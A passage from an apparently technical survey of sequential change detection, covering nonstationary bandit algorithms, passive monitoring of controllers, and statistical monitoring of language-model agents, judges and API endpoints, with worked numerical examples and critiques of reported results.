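The analysis assumes that rewards are zeros and ones, that each change moves a mean by at least 3ε, and that changes are far enough apart to estimate new baselines. If the operator knows the number of choices T and the number of changes γ, suitable values of h and α give a regret of order

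γ log(T)/Δ² + √(γT log(T/γ)),

where Δ is the smallest gap between the best option and another one. The second term has the same source as the square root in the road example. Random choices cost about αT in total, and each change goes undetected for a time proportional to 1/α. With the best α, the sum of the two losses grows like √(γT), apart from the logarithm. No algorithm can guarantee a regret of lower order than √T in this setting.

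For T = 100,000 choices and γ = 10 changes, Liu and colleagues suggest a starting value for α, the share of choices made at random, of √(γ/T) log(T/γ), or about 9%. Random picks then sample each option about once in 54 choices if there are five options, but once in 1,090 if there are 100, so detecting a change in a neglected option takes 20 times as long. In tests on clicks on Yahoo news articles, CUSUM-UCB's regret grew roughly as T^0.69 with five articles and T^0.85 with 100. In both tests, regret grew in proportion to T for three methods that only give more weight to recent data or restart on a schedule.

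### Choosing better probes

Random probing mostly observes options that haven't changed. *Learning Where to Look* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor that can observe only one of K streams at a time and doesn't know which of them a change will affect. Its method, UCB-CuSum, runs a bandit algorithm that uses each observation's log-likelihood ratio as its reward, so it learns to observe the stream with the strongest evidence of a change. The bandit algorithm restarts at regular intervals because it would otherwise settle on one stream before the change and rarely observe the others afterwards. If the distributions are known, the detection delay approaches log(ARL₀)/I, where I is the largest information number among the affected streams, and no method can improve on this leading term.

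In one simulation, a change shifted one of ten streams by one standard deviation and two others by 0.1 standard deviations. A monitor that samples the streams in turn observes the most strongly shifted stream only once every ten steps. UCB-CuSum had shorter delays than this monitor at the same ARL₀ for all the data distributions tested. *Quickest Causal Change Point Detection by Adaptive Intervention* (2025) proves a comparable lower bound on delay for monitors that choose interventions on a system, and gives two methods that attain it to first order.

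*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of actions an agent must probe. For example, if an action's reward is a linear function of five known features, probing five actions with linearly independent feature vectors is enough to reveal any change in that function, even if the agent has thousands of actions. The paper's method, DAL, alternates between probing such a set and running an ordinary bandit algorithm, which it restarts after an alarm. Unlike CUSUM-UCB, DAL doesn't need the number of changes as an input, but its guarantee still holds only if the changes are large enough and far enough apart.

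*DARLING* extends the approach to agents whose actions affect later states. It occasionally has the agent act at random for a whole episode and uses those data only for detection. Under its assumptions, including that random actions reach every state often enough, its regret matches the best possible order up to logarithmic factors.

The experiments provide less evidence about *DARLING*'s detector. Each ran for 50,000 episodes. At the prescribed probing rate, an agent with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode would probe about 19 times before the first alarm, giving 190 observations across 400 combinations of state, action and step. The detector needs at least 14 observations of a single combination to raise an alarm. *DARLING* earned more reward than its rivals, but in problems of this size most of that advantage would come from its learning algorithm.

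### When probing is unsafe or forbidden

An operator may not be allowed to make an aircraft or a drug-dosing system act worse on purpose, and certainly could not have it act at random for a whole episode. Even a small risk per probe adds up, because most scheduled probes happen while nothing is wrong. At the 6% rate, the delivery agent makes about 600 probes in 10,000 trips. If one side-road trip in 1,000 ends in a serious accident, the probes needed to find one change cause an average of 0.6 accidents.

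The two-threshold rule avoids many of these probes by waiting for evidence of a change, but this works only if ordinary operation can produce such evidence. An agent that always takes the main road has a likelihood ratio of 1 on every trip, so its CUSUM stays at zero and it never probes. The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, however, rises by 1 on each uninformative trip. With B = 100, the agent would start using the side road after about 100 trips and continue until one or more late parcels brought the statistic back down. In the long run, it would make roughly six probes in every 65 trips. The agent would therefore probe periodically even without evidence of a change. CUSUM is the better choice for an operator who wants probes only in response to evidence, but it will miss changes to the side road if the agent never takes it.

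An operator could also limit probing to low-stakes actions. The delivery agent could send parcels that aren't urgent by the side road, and overfilling a warehouse costs money but endangers nobody. DAL's theory allows any set of linearly independent actions, so an operator could choose harmless ones. Detection will be slow if the change barely affects the outcomes of those actions, and it fails if the outcomes of dangerous actions can change independently of the safe ones. Chen and colleagues also note that an external sensor can sometimes reveal a change without any probing, as a weather sensor does for a car.

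Some systems don't need probes to detect costly changes. Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026), in *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation*, studied controllers that try to keep a machine's output at zero. Take a machine that follows

yₙ₊₁ = a yₙ + b uₙ + noise.

The ideal command is uₙ = −(a/b)yₙ, which leaves only the noise in the output. If a rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while b stays at 1, the old controller leaves 0.3yₙ uncancelled and the output's variance rises by 10%. A monitor can detect this during ordinary operation by averaging the squared output. If a and b rise in the same proportion, the monitor can't detect the change because the output stays the same, but the old controller is still ideal.

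The algorithm therefore explores only at the start and after alarms, and its regret grows with the logarithm of T instead of the square root. After an alarm, it applies random commands to learn the new system, so a false alarm leads to unnecessary probing. The algorithm requires the noise variance and the smallest increase in output power worth detecting as inputs. Its guarantee is also very conservative. For the 10% increase, with noise bounded at three standard deviations, the proof requires a window of more than 100 million readings.

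Passive monitoring is enough when a change harms what the agent is already doing. It can miss an opportunity, such as the improved side road, or a fault in an action the agent rarely takes. A worn emergency brake, for example, doesn't affect ordinary driving, so an operator who can't test it on the road has to test it in a workshop.

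## Monitoring agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model writes text and calls software tools, for example to answer customers or fix code. It seldom receives a numerical reward from its environment, so the operator has to choose a score to monitor. The score can be whether each task succeeded, how often the agent refuses a request, or how often its tool calls return errors. It can also be a rating from a *judge* or *verifier*, a second model that grades the agent's work.

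Operators test such scores for three purposes, and "false alarm" means something different in each:

| Purpose | Null hypothesis | What a false alarm does |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a new version before release | This version succeeds often enough | Rejects a sound version |
| Stopping a failing run | This run will succeed | Stops a run that would have succeeded |
| Detecting drift across many runs | The scores follow the same distribution as before | Starts an investigation although nothing has changed |

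The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what the monitor is for. If an agent handles 100 tasks a day and succeeds on 90, a monitor that stops 5% of successful runs interrupts four or five good runs a day. That may be acceptable if the monitor catches failures early, but a drift monitor that raised four or five false alarms a day would be useless.

### Testing a new version before release

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) to check an agent's pass rate after a change of prompt, tool or model. Suppose a sound version passes 90% of trials and a bad one 80%, with a 5% risk of rejecting the sound version and a 10% risk of approving the bad one. Wald's identity then gives an average of about 54 trials for either version, compared with about 101 for a fixed-size test. The paper reports 34 trials for the bad version, but its formula gives 54. At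 $10 per trial, a plausible price for a complex agent, the SPRT saves about $470 per release.

The reduction in trials was larger in Bhardwaj's experiments, which used four models and three kinds of task. The SPRT stopped after 22 trials, 78% fewer than the 100 in the fixed-size test. But every trial passed, so the sum of log-likelihood ratios reached the acceptance threshold in the fewest trials possible. An agent that sometimes fails would need more trials to be accepted. The experiments also don't show whether the test detects a regression, because no version's pass rate had fallen.

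A second test in the same paper compares "fingerprints" of the agent's behaviour, such as its token use and the structure of its steps. It reported a change in 86% of checks. Bhardwaj counts these as detections but did not deliberately introduce a regression, so there is no way to tell them from false alarms.

AgentAssay can also start the sum from the previous version's results, which saves trials but can let a bad version through. In the example above, 20 earlier passes put the sum at −2.36, already below the acceptance boundary of −2.25, so the new version would pass without any trials.

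Repeated trials may also not be independent. Bhardwaj notes that some providers cache answers to identical requests. In the extreme case, an operator who repeats one prompt gets the first answer every time. An agent that is right 80% of the time then passes the test whenever its first answer is right, so its chance of approval is 80% instead of 10%. Varying the model's random seed can help, but testing many different tasks is safer.

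### Stopping a run that is going wrong

Each run of an agent consists of steps, such as a search or a calculation, and a verifier can score the run after every step. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, use these scores to test whether the run will end in success. Their statistic is the *density ratio*

Mₜ = p(S₁, …, Sₜ | the run fails) / p(S₁, …, Sₜ | the run succeeds),

where S₁, …, Sₜ are the scores so far. It is the likelihood ratio of the whole sequence, so the scores may depend on one another. On successful runs it has mean 1, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a probability α of ever reaching 1/α. If the operator accepts a 10% chance of stopping a successful run, the threshold is 10.

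Nobody knows the two densities, so E-valuator estimates their ratio from past runs. For each step, it trains a classifier to predict from the scores whether the run will succeed. If g is the predicted chance of success and π the share of past runs that succeeded, Bayes' rule gives

Mₜ ≈ ((1 − g)/g) × (π/(1 − π)).

Suppose 70% of past runs succeeded. If the classifier predicts a 20% chance of success, the ratio is 9.3, just below the threshold of 10. If it predicts 18%, the ratio is 10.6, which is high enough to stop the run. A small error in the classifier can therefore cause a false alarm. The estimated ratio may also have a mean above 1 on successful runs, and then Ville's inequality no longer applies. When Sadhuka and colleagues tried a slightly more lenient version of the 1/α rule with estimated ratios, it exceeded its false-alarm limit on four of six data sets.

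E-valuator sets its threshold using a separate set of successful runs. It records the highest ratio that each run reached, then sets the threshold high enough that, with high probability, no more than the permitted share of future successful runs will exceed it. For a 5% limit, divided as in the paper's experiments, this requires at least 116 successful runs, plus others to train the classifiers. With fewer than 116, the threshold is infinite and the monitor never stops a run. The guarantee also requires new runs to resemble the recorded ones.

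The six data sets contained mathematics problems (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and questions that mostly test knowledge (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). E-valuator kept to its false-alarm limit on all of them. These are the results for HotpotQA with a limit of 40%:

| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failed runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, fixed cut-off | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, lenient 1/α rule | 41% | 84% |
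| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

E-valuator detected the most failures among the methods that stayed within the limit, but the last two rows have different false-alarm rates, which accounts for part of the gap. The last method probably stopped so few runs because the verifier wrote its score as text and often repeated a few round numbers. Many runs then tie at the threshold, so it can't be set accurately.

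On MATH, stopping runs early with E-valuator was only slightly better than skipping problems at random. E-valuator used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the agent's accuracy, which fell from 57% to 49%. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have saved about as many tokens and kept 84% of the accuracy. E-valuator's best result on any data set was keeping 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens. The runs were short, often under ten steps. An agent that works for hours has more to gain from early stopping, but these experiments did not include one.

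### A single threshold against E-valuator

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (July 2026) asked in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* whether the density ratio is necessary. Their monitor stops a run as soon as the verifier's score falls below one fixed threshold, which they set from labelled runs. They tried one version that limits the false-alarm rate on average over possible calibration sets, and another that limits it with high probability for the operator's particular set.

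They compared both with E-valuator on MATH and on two collections of harmful output, FineHarm and Anthropic's Red Teaming data. The verifier scored each FineHarm answer token by token. In the Red Teaming data, people tried over several turns to get a model to misbehave.

The single thresholds and E-valuator's calibrated threshold stayed within their false-alarm limits throughout. With the 1/α threshold, E-valuator's false-alarm rate exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on MATH solutions from Mistral-7B, a small model that solved 26% of the problems.

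No method detected the most failures on every dataset. On MATH, the stricter single threshold and the calibrated E-valuator were about equal. The single thresholds did best on FineHarm, where a verifier trained for the task caught nearly all harmful answers. E-valuator did best on Red Teaming, where the verifier was weaker. This pattern makes sense because one bad score from a reliable verifier is enough to identify a failure, but a weaker verifier's scores have to be combined over several steps.

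The single thresholds raised alarms earlier on all three data sets. On MATH, the alarms came about halfway through a failed solution. However, Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the failures that each monitor detected, so a monitor that also catches subtle failures near the end of a run looks slower.

The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of test. On Mistral's solutions, replacing the verifier with the model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra work to record, reduced the share of failures detected from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm limit of 30%.

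The 1/α rule can also be used without an estimated ratio. *Trains but Doesn't Learn* (Ding and Zhan, 2026) applied it to model training with an e-process for bounded data, which needs no density estimates. The process tracked the gap between a model's error on clean examples and its error on the training data. It flagged 11 of 12 severely corrupted training runs, none of 11 with milder corruption, and none of 36 healthy runs. The median alarm came at step 250 of 300, so the monitoring saved little computation.

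### Detecting drift across many runs

A monitor of single runs restarts with each task, so it cannot accumulate evidence across runs that the agent has become less reliable. To detect such a decline, the operator needs to score each run and apply a CUSUM or e-detector to the sequence of scores.

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes monitoring as a change-point problem. Each interaction consists of a prompt with its context, a response, and any feedback from users or tools. The operator reduces each interaction to a score. Because users react to earlier answers, the scores depend on one another, so the monitor should test for a change in the distribution of each score given the past. The paper offers only this formulation, with no data or experiments.

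Xie also notes that guarantees calibrated before a change may no longer hold after it. For example, E-valuator's threshold may become unreliable if a new group of users sends longer tasks. Successful runs may then have more steps and reach higher ratios, so the monitor stops more than the permitted share of them. An operator who also runs a change detector should recalibrate E-valuator's threshold when the detector raises an alarm.

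In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues collected field data on how often language models change behind their public interfaces. They queried 189 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve a model, every hour for more than four months. Their test prompt was the letter "x", and they recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These vary a little even when the model stays the same, so their method compares averages over several requests.

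For six of the ten providers, Chauvin and colleagues list 36 likely changes in about 31 endpoint-years, slightly more than one per endpoint per year. For an agent handling 100 tasks a day, that is about one change every 32,000 tasks. The figure is rough because they used a heuristic rule to declare changes and had no independent record of what the providers had done. Some of the changes may be false alarms, and others may come from new hardware or software rather than a new model.

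Their method costs about 14 cents per endpoint a year, but it needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway, return. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. It searches for *border inputs*, prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, and sends them at a low temperature, which exaggerates small differences between the tokens' raw scores. At a temperature of 0.01, for example, moving the gap between the two scores from +0.01 to −0.01 cuts the first token's probability from 73% to 27%. At the usual temperature of 1, the same change moves it by only half a percentage point. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) compares responses to ordinary prompts and accumulates the evidence as e-values, so its test allows continuous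 monitoring.

These methods detect changes in a model, but they do not show whether it has become worse at the agent's work. Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of further training, which may make no difference to users. An operator could respond to such an alarm by repeating the release test.

### When the judge changes

A judge is a model that its provider may update. Suppose a judge decides whether each task succeeded and is always right, until an update makes it reject one good result in nine. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks now scores 80%, and a CUSUM with h = log 1000 raises an alarm after about 140 tasks although the agent hasn't changed. An update that makes the judge more lenient can hide a real decline. If the agent's success rate falls to 80% just as the judge starts to accept half of all failures, the score stays at 90%.

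*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes a change in the judge from a decline in the agent by using *anchors*, a fixed set of 200 items that people have already rated. After every fifth item in the stream, the current judge rates a random anchor again, and an e-process tests whether the average gap between judge and human ratings has changed. A decline in the agent can't affect the anchors, so an alarm on them suggests that the judge has changed.

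If the monitor on the agent's own scores raises an alarm first, the operator waits for a set number of further items before attributing the change to the agent, in case the monitor on the anchors also raises one. If it does so within that time, the operator concludes that the judge has changed. A real decline in the agent's performance at the same moment then goes unreported until the operator has re-established the judge's baseline.

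Li tested two real changes to a judge: a switch to another model version, which raised most ratings slightly, and a stricter prompt, which lowered most of them. Each stream had 1,200 items, with the change after the 300th. These are the results for three monitors that used the same anchor ratings of assistants' answers, with median delays in items:

| Monitor | Alarms when nothing changed | New model version detected | Stricter prompt detected |
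|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3% | 97%, after 498 | 97%, after 370 |
| Repeated 5% test on recent ratings | 75% | 73%, after 130 | 73%, after 138 |
| Page-Hinkley, calibrated | 8% | 8%, after 555 | 65%, after 530 |

The repeated test gives so many false alarms because it isn't corrected for being run many times. Page-Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, detected the new model version no more often than it raised alarms on unchanged streams. Its performance depends on an allowance like CUSUM's reference value k, so it might have done better if tuned to smaller shifts.

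Anchors help only if they reveal the judge's change soon enough. With the stricter prompt, the operator would have blamed the agent in 10 of 60 runs after waiting 50 items, and in 3 of 60 after waiting 300. In a test with an artificial change in the judge, using only 50 anchors and rating one after every 20 items led to the wrong verdict in 48 of 60 runs.

The false-alarm guarantee also assumes that the operator knows the judge's average rating of the anchors exactly. Li calculates this average from one stored rating per anchor. If the judge would rate the same anchor differently on repeated tries, this average is uncertain, and the error in it could eventually trigger a false alarm.

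### Changes in the mix of tasks

Suppose 80% of an agent's tasks are easy, with a success rate of 95%, and 20% are hard, with a success rate of 70%. The overall rate is 90%. If the share of hard tasks rises to 60%, the overall rate drops to 80% and the CUSUM raises an alarm, although the agent is as good as before on both kinds of task.

The operator can prevent changes in the mix of tasks from causing false alarms by giving each task its own likelihood ratio, as risk-adjusted charts in hospitals do for patients. If the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of failure, a failure adds 0.64 to the sum on an easy task and 0.43 on a hard one. A success subtracts 0.05 on an easy task and 0.26 on a hard one. While the agent is healthy, the average step is negative for both kinds of task, so no mixture of them makes the sum drift upwards. The operator must classify tasks by difficulty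 without using their results.

Pooling all tasks can also hide a decline in one topic. In Li's tests, ratings fell for one topic on one quality, such as the helpfulness of creative writing. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild version of this decline, even when the more reliable of two judges rated 30% of the items. Separate monitors for each topic detected it in some runs. If one topic makes up a sixth of the tasks and its success rate falls from 90% to 80%, the overall rate falls only to 88.3%. A monitor for that topic alone gains about five times as much evidence per task handled as a pooled one, which usually outweighs the higher threshold that several monitors need.

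### Labels that arrive late

If it takes a week to learn whether a task succeeded, an agent that handles 100 tasks a day completes 700 tasks before the first evidence of a decline arrives. A less accurate score can reveal the decline sooner if it is available immediately. Suppose a judge flags 60% of failed tasks and 5% of successful ones. When the success rate falls from 90% to 80%, the share of flagged tasks rises from 10.5% to 16%. Each task then adds an average of 0.014 to the log-likelihood ratio, compared with 0.044 when the true results are used. At that rate, it takes about 490 tasks to reach a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 1. The true results reach it after about 156 tasks, but because they arrive a week late, the agent has completed about 856 tasks by then.

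Late labels can also cause false alarms if failures become known sooner than successes. Suppose customers report failures on the same day, while the operator counts a task as a success after a week without complaints. Normally each day brings 10 failures and 90 successes. If traffic doubles, each day brings 20 failures, but successes stay at 90 a day for the first week because they come from tasks done the week before. Failures now make up 18% of the results, above the CUSUM's break-even rate of 14.5%. The statistic W rises by about 3.3 a day and passes log 1000 in about two days, although the agent still succeeds on 90% of its tasks. The operator can prevent this by holding back each day's failures until that day's successes are known, but this delays every detection by a week.
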